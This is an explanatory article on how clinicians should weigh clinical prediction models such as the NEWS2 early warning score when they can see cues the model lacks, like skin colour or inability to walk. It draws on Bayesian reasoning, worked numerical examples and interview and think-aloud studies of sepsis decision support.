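# Missing contextual cues and clinicians' reliance on clinical prediction models

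## What can a clinician see that a prediction model cannot?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses recorded data about a patient to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as death within a month or admission to intensive care. Hospitals deliver these estimates through clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians risk estimates, alerts or recommendations about a particular patient. The clinician who reads the estimate has usually met the patient as well, and may have noticed things that the model had no data on. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have asked how this extra information changes the weight clinicians give to the estimate, and whether it should.

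Suppose a woman of 74 comes to an emergency department with a suspected chest infection. She is alert and breathes 22 times a minute. Her oxygen saturation is 95% on room air, her systolic blood pressure 108, her pulse 96 and her temperature 37.6 °C. Hospitals in England combine these measurements in the National Early Warning Score, now in its second version, NEWS2. On the chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), she gets two points for her breathing rate and one each for her oxygen, blood pressure and pulse, for a total of 5. That total puts her at moderate risk of dying or becoming severely ill, according to *Evaluating risk*, part of the sepsis guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). The nurse who took the measurements thinks she is much sicker than that, based on signs the chart has no place to record. The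 woman's face is ashen, she is using her shoulders to breathe, and she needed two people to get her from the wheelchair to the bed, although her daughter says she did her own shopping on Monday.

Official guidance allows for the nurse's opinion. NICE advises staff to consider rating a patient's risk above the level given by the score if the skin looks mottled or ashen, or if the lips or tongue are blue, but it does not say how much higher. The Royal College of Physicians (2017), in its full report on NEWS2, recommends that concern about a patient "should always override the NEWS" when the professional at the bedside thinks care needs to be escalated. Neither piece of advice covers lowering the risk rating of a patient who looks well.

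### What goes in and what comes out

NEWS2 is one of the simplest of these tools. Staff score six measurements and add the scores together, with two more points if the patient is on oxygen. To interpret the total, someone has to look up what happened to earlier patients with the same total. The Royal College of Physicians reports that, among 2,003 patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those who scored 0 to 4 on arrival died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% of those who scored 5 or 6 and 27.6% of those who scored 9 or more. Other models are far larger. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis model at Duke University that updates its predictions every five minutes and whose developers analysed 86 variables.

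A model of this kind, large or small, gives roughly the frequency of the outcome among patients whose recorded values resembled this patient's. The 11.3% is therefore an average over patients who differed in ways the model did not record, such as whether they looked ashen or arrived on a stretcher. It can be accurate for the group and still be a poor guide to the risk for the woman in the wheelchair.

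Her colour is a hidden predictor, meaning that it helps predict the outcome but was not available to the model. Machine learning papers call this an "unobservable". Her colour is also a contextual cue, which is a hidden predictor that the clinician can perceive or look up. Bacteria in her blood that no laboratory has yet grown would be a hidden predictor but not a contextual cue, because the nurse can neither perceive them nor look them up.

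Reliance is how far a person's final judgement moves towards the model's output. If the nurse would have put the chance of death at 30% on her own, and settles on 25% after seeing the model's 11%, she has moved 5 of the 19 percentage points between the two estimates. Discounting means giving the output less weight than usual, for example because the nurse knows that the model ignores colour. An override is a final decision that goes against the model's recommendation. For a score of 5 the recommended response is an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or acute team nurse, so a nurse who calls the critical care team at once has overridden it. She could also discount the score heavily and still call the ward doctor. Hospitals can count overrides easily, but the count is only a rough measure of reliance.

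### Why cues go missing

Some cues never enter the record. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients* (Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues, 2015) reviewed 18 studies of what makes ward nurses uneasy about a patient, and reduced 170 descriptions to 37 signs. Many concern colour and effort of breathing, such as a patient who is "just a bit paler" or cannot get through a sentence. Others are vaguer ("not patient's normal face"), and some nurses could give no reason beyond a gut feeling. Nurses reported such worry both with and without a change in vital signs. But the signs also include fever and falling oxygen saturation, so a worried nurse is sometimes reacting to the same numbers that make up a prediction score.

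Other cues are recorded only as free text. Cancer specialists judge how well a patient manages daily activity and grade this "performance status", usually on the Eastern Cooperative Oncology Group (ECOG) scale, which runs from 0 for a patient with no limits on mobility to 5 for one who has died. *A framework for evaluating clinical artificial intelligence systems without ground-truth annotations* draws on an American cancer database in which the grade is sometimes in a structured field and sometimes in free text. *Harnessing explainable artificial intelligence for patient-to-clinical-trial matching* reports patient files with no grade, only a phrase such as "wheelchair bound". A model built on structured fields cannot use that phrase, but a doctor who opens the file can read it in seconds.

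Information can also come too late. *Interpretable admission-stage machine learning for early Sepsis-3 identification in the emergency department* (2026) points out that emergency doctors must often decide on treatment before microbiology has confirmed an infection. The Royal College of Physicians preferred vital signs to blood tests for detecting sepsis because blood tests take time. While results are pending, they are usually unavailable to the clinician as well as the model. But the clinician can have newer information than the model when a patient changes between two sets of observations. NICE advises staff to recalculate NEWS2 every hour for patients at moderate risk. If a patient turns grey twenty minutes after the last set, her score is out of date, but a nurse may see the change.

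Some information is in the record but the model does not use it. The College's working group considered including age, urine output, pain and chronic illness in the score. It left them all out, partly to keep the score simple and partly because it argued that pain and chronic illness would show in the vital signs anyway. Staff were to weigh these factors separately. The decision to leave out age looks doubtful. *One Score Fits All?* (2026), a review of early warning scores in older people, cites a Danish study of several hospitals in which NEWS underestimated the risk of death in patients over 80. Whether a cue is hidden also depends on the model. Skin colour earns no points in NEWS2, for example, but it is one of NICE's high-risk criteria for patients outside hospital.

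A patient's preferences differ from other contextual cues because they bear more on what to do than on what will happen. They often appear in free-text notes about the goals of care, which include the patient's priorities and "code status", the instruction on whether to attempt resuscitation. Suppose the woman's score rises to 8, which calls for the critical care team, but she has said that she does not want intensive care. Her doctor may keep her on the ward, and an audit would record an override even though the doctor agreed entirely with the score.

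### How much appearance and gait reveal

At Hillerød University Hospital in Denmark, phlebotomists, who normally draw blood, looked briefly at 6,382 arriving patients, noted their main complaint, and sorted them into four colour-coded levels of urgency. Trained nurses sorted nearly all the same patients with the department's formal triage tool. *Comparison of systematic triage with clinical assessment in prediction of short-term mortality* reports that the phlebotomists' quick assessments predicted 30-day mortality better than the tool did, with an area under the curve of 0.73 against 0.62. (The area is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as more urgent than one who survived; 0.5 is no better than chance.) The two methods agreed little more often than expected by chance. However, the phlebotomists knew the complaint and could see roughly how old each patient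 was, so pallor and posture cannot explain all of their accuracy.

In *The Value of the First Clinical Impression as Assessed by 18 Observations* (Tschoellitsch, Krummenacker and colleagues, 2023), a medical student in Linz recorded 18 observations about each of 1,506 emergency patients, including skin colour, breathing, posture, clothes and whether the patient had brought a suitcase. Together, the observations predicted hospital admission well (area under the curve 0.80). Age was the strongest predictor, followed by the ability to walk. The observations did not predict death in hospital, but only ten patients died, too few to tell whether they could. The doctors who decided whom to admit could also see who was on a stretcher, so the ability to walk may have predicted their decision as much as the patient's illness.

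Death within a fixed time is harder to predict. In *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025) asked physicians in Basel for their first impressions of 444 patients with signs of infection. These patients had a median NEWS of 5 and were much like the woman above. The physicians were good at telling which patients had bacterial infections. They judged 82 patients more likely than not to die within 30 days, and 16 of those patients died, as did 12 others whom they had expected to survive. A nurse's alarm about a patient with a score of 5 is therefore informative, but it will often be wrong.

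For gait the evidence is more precise. Kayambankadzanja, Schell and colleagues (2019), in *Inability to Walk Predicts Death among Adult Patients in Hospitals in Malawi*, asked 1,094 inpatients to stand up and walk five steps, and scored them on the original NEWS at the same time. Of those who could not walk unaided, 15.8% died in hospital, against 2.5% of those who could. Simple subtraction from the published counts separates the patients into four groups:

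| NEWS | Walks unaided? | Patients | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or less | Yes | 493 | 8 (1.6%) |
| 6 or less | No | 244 | 17 (7.0%) |
| More than 6 | Yes | 158 | 8 (5.1%) |
| More than 6 | No | 199 | 53 (26.6%) |

Within each band of the score, patients who could not walk died four to five times as often as those who could. The bands are wide, and patients who could not walk may have had higher scores within each one, so the table probably overstates what the ability to walk would add to an exact score. The reason a patient cannot walk also matters. When Kayambankadzanja and colleagues reclassified patients whose difficulty came from a physical impairment as able to walk, the odds ratio for death rose from 7.4 to 11.1. A nurse usually knows whether a broken leg or exhaustion keeps a patient in bed, but a yes-or-no field for walking would not record the difference.

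### Models that read notes and pictures

Newer models can use many cues that older ones could not. Brann, Sterling and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing*, used nurses' free-text triage notes and other data available at triage from more than a million visits. Liu, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Mobility Functional Status Ascertainment in Electronic Health Records using Large Language Models*, used an open language model to extract patients' mobility from 600 clinical notes. They reported about 95% accuracy per patient, counting the model's reasonable guesses as correct. *Large language models enable prognostic stratification of cancer patients* (2026) used a language model to infer patients' physical condition from notes and checked the results against recorded ECOG grades. Some patient preferences have been harder to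 extract. *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information* (2026) compared two models with clinicians' annotations on 100 notes, and the better model did well on code status but less well on who should decide for the patient. Models can also use pictures, and *Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* (2021) applied image analysis to sick faces.

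Fewer predictors are now hidden from models, and which ones stay hidden depends more on what people write down. A language model can use the word "ashen" only if someone typed it, and a busy nurse may type it an hour later or not at all. A photograph of a patient's face doesn't show how the patient walks from the chair to the bed. A note also contains the nurse's judgement as well as her observations, so if the model's estimate matches hers, that may be partly because the model used her judgement as an input.

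A model with a patient's whole medical record can still fail because the record leaves out relevant context. In the perspective article *One Patient, Many Contexts*, Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) describe contextual errors, a term for which they cite a book on health care by Weiner and Schwartz. These are outputs that seem appropriate on the medical record but are flawed because context is missing or misunderstood. Li, Reis and colleagues argue that two common causes are using a model outside the hospital, region or population it was trained on, and training it on general literature and exam-style questions that are less complex than real care.

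One of their vignettes concerns a patient who arrives at an emergency department with severe symptoms. She often misses routine visits and has never followed up a referral to oncology. A clinician reminds her to book the appointment, but the reminder is useless if she lives far from the clinic, has no transport or childcare, or can't take time off work. Her record includes the referral but not the reason she didn't go. Since a clinician makes the error here, it is not unique to machines.

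Li and colleagues propose "context-switching", in which models adjust their reasoning to the specialty, the population or the available data without retraining. No experiment has tested this yet. It would help most when the data include the relevant context but the model misuses it. Someone would still have to ask why the woman missed her appointments, because the data don't include her reason.

### Missing, known to be missing, and held

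Three questions about a cue are easily confused: whether it is missing from the model, whether the clinician knows it is missing, and whether the clinician has observed it. NEWS2, for example, does not include the patient's colour. An emergency nurse who sees that a patient is ashen and knows that the score omits colour has a reason to depart from the score and knows in which direction. How far she should depart from it can be calculated. A colleague who also sees the patient, but assumes that the hospital's software accounts for colour, may leave the score unadjusted. A doctor who hears the score over the telephone may know that it omits colour but not know what colour the patient is. It makes sense for that doctor to ask, or to come and look, because knowing only that the cue is missing gives no reason to raise the estimate rather than lower it.

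Doctors also make errors when they believe that a model lacks information it already uses. A doctor who wrongly thinks that a model leaves out the patient's age, for example, will count age twice.

Studies differ in whether they change what participants know about the model or about the patient. Some experiments tell participants that a model lacks a variable, while others give a radiologist the patient's history. Studies that count overrides on a ward generally do neither, and they seldom establish what the staff believed about the model's inputs. A finding that doctors override alerts after seeing the patient therefore doesn't prove that a warning label would make them rely on the model less. The studies of glances and gait are even less direct evidence about the effect of a label. They show that a cue predicts something, but none of them gave clinicians a score with and without a notice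 of what it omits. Most participants in studies that did make that comparison were not clinicians.

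## How much should a missing cue lower the weight given to a model?

A nurse who learns that a score ignores skin colour may wonder how much less she should trust it. If the model is calibrated, the omission alone is no reason to trust it less. A calibrated model's estimates match observed frequencies, so about 20 of every 100 patients given a 20% risk of death go on to die. Some of those 100 looked gravely ill and most did not, and the 20% is the average over all of them. With Y for the outcome, X for the recorded data and z for the possible values of the missing cue, the relation is:

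P(Y | X) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) × P(z | X)

The risk given the recorded data is the average of the risks at each value of the cue, weighted by how common that value is among patients with the same recorded data. The formula also holds if X stands for the model's output instead of its inputs.

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that a different set of predictors puts a patient in a different group, with a different risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Nobody can measure one patient's probability of death, but *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) explains that data can show the average over a large group and so prove a model wrong about that group. Calibration guarantees only that predictions match such group averages. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) warns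 against assuming that features not used to define the groups carry no information about the individual.

### Adjusting the estimate for one patient

Suppose a calibrated model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20% risk of death, and 200 of them die. If 100 of the patients look gravely ill and 65 of those die, the other 135 deaths are among the remaining 900 patients, a rate of 15%.

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the cue is. Of the 200 patients who die, 65 looked gravely ill, or 32.5%. Of the 800 who survive, 35 did, or about 4.4%. The look is about 7.4 times as common among those who die, and this is its likelihood ratio. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction*, a guide to reasoning about heart attacks, describes how the doctor converts the probability to odds, multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, and converts the result back. A risk of 20% is odds of 0.25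 (20 to 80). Multiplying by 7.4 gives odds of about 1.86, which convert back to a risk of 65% (1.86 divided by 2.86).

For a patient who does not look gravely ill, the likelihood ratio is about 0.71, which lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. The cue therefore raises the estimate by 45 percentage points in one patient out of ten and lowers it by 5 points in the other nine. A doctor who has not seen the patient should keep the estimate at 20%.

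### The same weight for every patient

Clinicians rarely know a cue's likelihood ratio. More often they compare their overall impression of the patient with the model's estimate. Suppose that a clinician, without the model, would give patients who look gravely ill an 80% risk and the others 5%. She overreacts to the cue, but in the right direction. If she always gives equal weight to her own estimate and the model's 20%, she gets 50% for the first group and 12.5% for the second. Her estimate is then 15 points too low for the patients who look gravely ill, whose risk the cue changes most, and 2.5 points too low for the others.

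The table compares this policy with some others. The last column shows the squared distance from the true risk, averaged over all 1,000 patients, so lower is better.

| Policy | Looks gravely ill (true risk 65%) | Does not (true risk 15%) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20% | 20% | 225 |
| Clinician alone | 80% | 5% | 112.5 |
| Half model, half clinician | 50% | 12.5% | 28.1 |
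| One quarter model, three quarters clinician | 65% | 8.75% | 35.2 |
| Two fifths model, three fifths clinician | 56% | 11% | 22.5 |

Averaging the model's and the clinician's estimates with equal weight is much more accurate than using either alone. Suppose the clinician learns that the model cannot use appearance and cuts its weight from a half to a quarter for every patient. Her estimate becomes exactly right for the patients who look gravely ill but worse for the other 900, and her average accuracy falls. The best single weight for the model, two fifths, is only slightly better than a half. To get both groups right, she would have to give the model a weight of a quarter for patients who look gravely ill and two thirds for the rest.

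A notice about a missing cue therefore helps if it makes clinicians vary the model's weight from patient to patient, but it can do harm if it makes them discount the model equally for every patient. Using the same weights in every case is called naïve advice weighting, and the experiments that tested for it used mostly lay people.

### The broken leg

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared experts' judgement with simple formulas. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells its most famous example. An actuarial table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should put the chance that he goes near zero, however reliable the table has been.

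The broken leg is a rare contextual cue that makes the outcome nearly certain. Looking gravely ill is much weaker evidence, since 35 of the 100 patients in the example who looked that way survived. It justifies raising the estimated risk of death from 20% to 65%. A clinician who treats it like a broken leg and raises the estimate to 95% overestimates the risk by 30 percentage points.

Meehl doubted that people would use such exceptions sparingly. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), he, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones. Suppose a clinician assessing the 1,000 patients knows that the risk is 65% for those who look gravely ill and 15% for the rest. She recognises all 100 who look gravely ill, but also sees grave illness in some of the other 900, and overestimates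 the risk for each of these by 50 percentage points. If she makes this mistake with 90 patients, her mean squared error is 225, the same as if she had left everyone at 20%. If she makes it with more than 90, she would do better to ignore the cue.

It is less clear how far Meehl's evidence applies to a clinician with extra information. Recht cites two large reviews comparing clinicians with formulas. In the first, of 136 predictions, formulas were better by about five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were roughly level in 48%, and clinicians were substantially better in under 6%. In the second, of 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52% and clinicians in 10%. But Meehl's question, as Recht sets it out, assumes that clinician and formula have the same data. Patients with the same recorded values must then get the same prediction, and under the Brier score, which squares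 the gap between forecast and outcome, the best prediction is the outcome rate among those patients. A clinician with the same data can at best match a formula that predicts this rate. A clinician who has also seen the patient can split the group in two and use the rate in each part, so this proof does not rule out her doing better.

Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice things that formulas miss. He proposed that when a clinician insists that a case is different, someone should look up how often she has been right when she felt that way. If her record is worse than the actuarial table's, he thought, it would be wise to ignore her, and "always the actuary will have the final word". But detailed impressions are hard to check. The statistician Philip Dawid observes in *On Individual Risk* (2014) that the more detailed the information behind a forecast, the harder it is to make the forecast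 valid, and that practitioners' confident judgements can be far from valid. A hospital can check a nurse's record with patients who looked ashen, but it would struggle to do so for patients who looked ashen, had stopped joking with the porter and reminded her of a previous patient, because there would be so few of them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

The likelihood ratio of 7.4 came from patients who all had the same estimate from the model. A ratio calculated across patients in general can be much too large, because it can count evidence the model has already used. For example, breathless patients often have low oxygen levels and fast breathing, and a model that uses those measurements has already raised its risk estimate for them. Suppose breathlessness is four times as common among patients who die as among those who survive, but only 1.5 times as common when comparing patients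 with the same oxygen level and breathing rate. If the model estimates a 20% risk, the first ratio raises it to 50% and the second to 27%.

The problem is familiar in diagnosis. *A Novel Bayesian General Medical Diagnostic Assistant Achieves Superior Accuracy* gives the example of a painful, swollen and red knee. All three findings can be signs of the same inflamed joint, so each matters only for what it adds to those already known. Similarly, *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* says that for tests done in sequence, it is a strong assumption that two results are independent given the patient's true condition.

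Nieboer, Vergouwe and colleagues (2016), in *Improving prediction models with new markers*, describe a method that avoids double counting. They multiply the odds from an existing model by a likelihood ratio that holds the model's own predictors constant. They used this method to add a newer marker, the Prostate Health Index, to a prostate cancer calculator based on a PSA blood test, prostate size and a rectal examination. The area under the curve rose from 0.69 to 0.74. But the fuller version of the method required estimating ten parameters from patients at a single site, and its predictions at the other sites were far too extreme. A clinician who judges from memory how much breathlessness adds to an oxygen reading is attempting the same calculation with less data.

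One real cue, inability to walk unaided, seems to overlap modestly with NEWS. Among the Malawian inpatients described earlier, the published counts imply that it was 2.2 times as common in those who died as in those who survived. The ratio was 2.1 among patients with a NEWS of 6 or less and 1.8 among those with higher scores. The score apparently captures a little of the information in patients' gait, although the bands are too wide to show exactly how much. A ratio of 1.8 would raise a 20% risk to about 31%, a much smaller change than in the invented example.

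Double counting is harder to avoid when the clinician has an overall impression rather than a single cue. A nurse's feeling that a patient has an 80% chance of dying is usually based on the vital signs as well as the patient's colour. Treating that feeling and the model's score as independent evidence counts the vital signs twice, an error called signal dependence neglect.

### When a model helps and when it does harm

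In theory, people who combine information perfectly can only gain from having more of it. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) applies this to knowledge that a person has and an algorithm lacks, which can only lower the expected squared error of someone who follows Bayes' rule. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* that when a person combines information imperfectly, the benefit she gets from a model's output equals the value of the new information in it minus a penalty for the way she misuses it. If the penalty is larger than that value, she would have done better without the model.

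One of their examples is a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. The doctor and the model each detect 70% of cases, and each raises a false alarm in 1% of healthy patients. After an alarm from either one, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If both raise an alarm based on separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. But if both reacted to the same blood test, the second alarm adds no information. The chance is still 6.5%, though a doctor who treats the alarms as independent will believe it is 83.1%.

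To study partial overlap, Amin and colleagues imagine a large pool of small cues of equal quality. The clinician averages the cues she has, and the model averages the cues it has. The overlap coefficient, λ, is the share of the model's cues that the clinician already knows. The quality of each source is its precision, the inverse of its variance: τ₀ for what was known beforehand, τ_H for the clinician and τ_A for the model. On her own, the clinician has an expected squared error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). If she sees the model's output and treats it as independent of her own information, her expected squared error is:

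1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The second term is the loss due to the overlap. If λ is below one half, more of the model's cues are new to her than already known, and the model improves her decisions however weak it is. If λ is above one half, the model improves her decisions only when τ_A is greater than (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1), and makes them worse when τ_A is less than that.

Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the clinician already knows two thirds of the model's cues. A model with a precision below about 0.67 then makes her decisions worse. Between 0.67 and about 1.11, the clinician with the model does better than either alone. Above 1.11, the model does best by itself, because she double counts the cues they share. If she knows more than three quarters of its cues, combining the two is never the best choice. With an overlap of two thirds and a model precision of 0.5, though, using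 the model raises her squared error by only about 1%.

A contextual cue that only the clinician has raises τ_H but leaves λ unchanged, because λ is a share of the model's cues. When the overlap is above one half, a clinician who has seen the patient therefore needs a better model than a colleague who has not, or the model's output will do her more harm than good.

These results assume that clinicians combine their own cues perfectly, which suits clinical scores badly. The nurse who took the measurements for NEWS2 knows every input to the score, so her λ is 1, and in this framework she could learn nothing new from the score. But Meehl's evidence suggests that people combine cues less well than formulas do, and a score can help her simply by adding up the measurements consistently. Amin and colleagues did not test the framework on clinicians, and they leave measuring overlap in real settings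 to future work. Earlier experiments with radiologists had estimated some of the weights involved.

### What counts as appropriate reliance

Researchers often call reliance appropriate when people accept a model's correct recommendations and reject its wrong ones. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that this definition leads to contradictions. When people with a model do better than people alone but worse than the model alone, they have presumably relied on it too little. Yet most of their errors may come from accepting wrong recommendations, which the usual definition counts as relying on it too much. The definition also depends on how each case turned out, which people don't know when they decide.

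Guo and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the model's recommendation when it differs from her own. This is a rate over many choices, unlike the nurse's shift from 30% to 25%, which happened within one case. The appropriate level of reliance is the rate at which a rational decision-maker with the same information would follow the model to get the best expected result. Following the model more often than that is over-reliance, and less often is under-reliance.

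A nurse can follow a model at the right rate and still make bad decisions. Suppose that in 200 cases she wants to call the critical care team and the score recommends a ward doctor. In 100 of them the patient is ashen and struggling to breathe, and the nurse is usually right. In the other 100 she has a vague unease that has been a poor guide before. A rational decision-maker would follow the score only in the second hundred, so the appropriate level of reliance is 50%. If the nurse follows it in 50 cases of each kind, her level of reliance is also 50%, but she has called only a ward doctor for 50 of the ashen patients, and an audit of her override rate would not detect the problem.

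Guo and colleagues call the loss "discrimination loss" when a clinician fails to distinguish cases where the model's recommendation is better from cases where her own is better. They call it "reliance loss" when she follows the model too often or too rarely. They measure both by their effect on results, so a wrong choice between two almost equally good recommendations counts for little. To set the scale, they compare a rational decision-maker who must always follow the same source with one who can choose case by case. The difference between their results is the most that a clinician can gain by choosing when to override the model.

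### If the model is not calibrated for local patients

So far the model's 20% has been right on average. If it is wrong at a particular hospital, clinicians there may have good reason to discount it for every patient. In the prostate study, Nieboer and colleagues report that 24% of the men used to develop the calculator had cancer, compared with 42% to 58% at the five sites that supplied the new marker. The calculator's estimates at those sites were also too spread out, with an average calibration slope of 0.77, where 1 is ideal. The first step with such a problem is to correct the model's estimates for all patients.

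The size of the correction depends on why the model is wrong. Suppose that at a new hospital 30% of the patients to whom the model gives a 20% risk actually die. The reason may be that more of them look gravely ill, say 30% instead of 10%, while the risks within each group are still 65% and 15%. The averaging formula then gives 30% (0.3 × 65 + 0.7 × 15). A missing cue can therefore make a model wrong in a new place if the cue is more common there. A doctor on the telephone should use 30%. A nurse at the bedside should still use 65% or 15%, and her old calculation, starting from 20% with a likelihood ratio of 7.4, still gives the right answer. If she first corrected the estimate to 30% and then applied the old ratio, she would get 76%, which is too high.

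Another possible reason is that patients die more often at this hospital whether or not they look ill, perhaps because treatment starts later. In that case she should correct the starting estimate first, and if the likelihood ratio is unchanged, 76% is about right. A nurse who notices only that the model's estimates are too low cannot tell which reason applies. The hospital could find out by following up both patients who look ill and patients who do not.

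Estimates for individuals can also vary a great deal between models that perform equally well overall. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the statistical method, the definitions of some measurements and the hospital that supplied the training data. They applied every model to the same 100 patients. Even with 10,000 patients in each training set, the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient spanned 39 percentage points on average. All of the models drew on the same six candidate predictors, so the choice of candidates cannot explain the spread. A likelihood ratio of 7.4 raises an estimate of 20% to 65%. If an equally good model could have estimated 10% or 40% instead, the same ratio would give 45% or 83%.

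Models also go out of date. Recht notes that technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades. Barreñada and colleagues recommend that hospitals monitor their models and update them with local data. In the prostate study, the simplest update, which rescaled the old calculator's output and added the new marker, brought the average calibration slope to 0.96. But the slope ranged from 0.55 to 1.72 across the tests, so an update based on one hospital's patients could still be badly wrong at another.

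## Do clinicians set model outputs aside because a cue is missing?

When clinicians explain why they would not follow a prediction model, they often mention information that it lacks. They may be right that the information is missing but mistaken about why they rejected the output. Interviews are good evidence of what clinicians think a model leaves out, but weaker evidence of why they override it.

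### Two sets of interviews

Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two hospitals in Brisbane, Australia. Both hospitals use the Queensland Adult Deterioration Detection System (Q-ADDS), an early warning score similar to NEWS2. Q-ADDS combines vital signs, oxygen flow, consciousness and new agitation into a score from 0 to 8 or more. Staff also record pain and urine output, but neither affects the score.

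The clinicians said Q-ADDS often left out information they needed, including the patient's current illnesses, medicines and earlier observations. A patient with chronic lung disease may always have low oxygen, and staff may expect several hours of low blood pressure in a patient being treated for septic shock. One registrar said the trend mattered most, because a fast heart rate is normal for some patients but new and worrying in others. These are all contextual cues, although clinicians usually find them in the record rather than at the bedside. Each cue is a reason to discount only some high scores, so lung disease may explain a score raised by low oxygen but not one raised by a fast heart rate.

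The doctors said they gave more weight to a nurse's concern than to the score. That makes sense if the nurse has noticed something the score omits, but the concern may rest partly on the same measurements. An interview also cannot show what these doctors do when a worried nurse reports a low score.

Hospital rules limit what a nurse can do when a model is missing a cue. When a score reaches an alert threshold, the nurse must examine the patient and, at higher levels, notify a doctor, even if she thinks the alert is wrong. She can still tell the doctor that she doubts the score, but a count of completed calls would not show this. Some participants also said they were reluctant to act when their own view differed from the model's recommendation. A clinician may therefore know of a relevant cue and not use it.

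For *Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool (ALERT)*, Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 clinicians who cared for outpatients with advanced cancer, including oncologists, nurses and social workers. ALERT estimates whether a patient will die within six months, so that staff can start conversations earlier about prognosis and the patient's wishes. The interviews took place before the model came into use, so participants could only guess how they would react to it.

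The clinicians generally welcomed the model but expected to combine its estimates with their own judgement. They also wanted to know what data it used and how accurate it was. The most specific omission they raised was new treatment. An oncologist pointed out that therapies change and new trials open, which could alter the prediction. A new drug differs from a cue such as pallor because the hospital could correct for it by updating the model. Until then, an oncologist who knows that a patient is about to start an effective new drug has good reason to discount a pessimistic estimate.

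Some participants thought that closeness to patients could mislead clinicians. A social worker hoped that the model would "temper some oncologists' optimism" about patients they had grown fond of. Those oncologists may overestimate how long a patient has to live even though they know far more about the patient than any model does.

### Sepsis advice in intensive care

Several studies by overlapping teams have watched clinicians make decisions with a model's advice, rather than only interviewing them. In the first, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023), 24 intensive-care clinicians from one American hospital system thought aloud while choosing treatments for four patients with sepsis, whose cases came from real hospital records. For three of the four patients, the clinicians also saw a model's advice on intravenous fluids and on vasopressors, which are drugs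 that raise blood pressure. The researchers deliberately picked moments when the model's advice differed from what doctors had most often done.

Seeing the model's advice changed decisions only a little. Participants chose the same combination of treatments as the model in about 42% of decisions when they saw its advice, compared with 33% when they didn't. Individuals varied much more than these averages suggest. Seven clinicians ignored the model throughout. Three either accepted its advice completely or decided for themselves, and two accepted some part of it every time. The other twelve did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiating, such as giving the recommended fluids but not the vasopressor, changing the dose, or delaying one treatment to see whether the other worked. In 14 of their 36 decisions with the model, they agreed with it about one treatment and not the other. An audit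 that records only whether a clinician followed the advice would count many of these decisions as overrides, even where the advice had changed the plan.

Eleven of the 24 clinicians said they would want to check something at the bedside that the model had no data on. Some would raise the patient's legs or use ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. Three mentioned the patient's general appearance. One said that a bedside test would give "better quality data than the algorithm has available", and that it was unfair to expect the algorithm to match it.

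But participants in the study did not see the patients. They had only the numerical record and a short description of each patient, which the researchers wrote so that it added nothing to guide treatment beyond what was in the dataset. Participants did not know how the patients looked or how they would respond to a leg raise. Not having this information might have been a reason to wait, but not to choose more or less fluid than the model recommended. Participants still departed from the full recommendation in more than half of their decisions.

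Participants often explained individual decisions using information on the screen. One preferred fluids because the patient was young, had no heart problems and had lost a lot of fluid. Another objected that a recommended dose was so small it was "like sprinkling water on her". Eight expected the model to follow treatment guidelines and were suspicious when it did not. Sivaraman and colleagues thought that participants used the contrast between the model's data and bedside information to assert that human decisions were better, without rejecting the model outright. On that reading, the missing cue partly served to justify a preference that clinicians already had.

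One participant also seems to have inferred that the model lacked a cue it may have used. This clinician had assumed that a recommendation depended on central venous pressure, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, then noticed that the chart explaining the recommendation did not include it. The chart listed only the five variables that had contributed most, so the model could have used central venous pressure without the chart showing it.

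Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (*Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 2026) joined six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 fellows (doctors in specialist training) to think aloud about four complicated sepsis cases. The fellows saw different kinds of output from a newer model, including risk estimates, unusual features of the case, what other doctors had done for similar patients, and recommended treatments. The researchers identified eleven ways this information affected the fellows' reasoning.

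One response was adaptation, in which many fellows agreed that a patient might eventually need a second vasopressor but wanted to change the timing, for example by giving fluids first and adding the drug only if her blood pressure did not respond. Another was "justified rejection", in which arguing against the model helped a fellow reach a decision. When the model's recommendation was to give one patient neither fluids nor vasopressors, a fellow looked for reasons why she needed vasopressors and arrived at a possible diagnosis of kidney failure caused by liver disease, based on a high creatinine level and a lack of urine, both in the record. The fellow rejected the advice because of a different interpretation of recorded data, so the decision should not be counted as a response to a missing cue.

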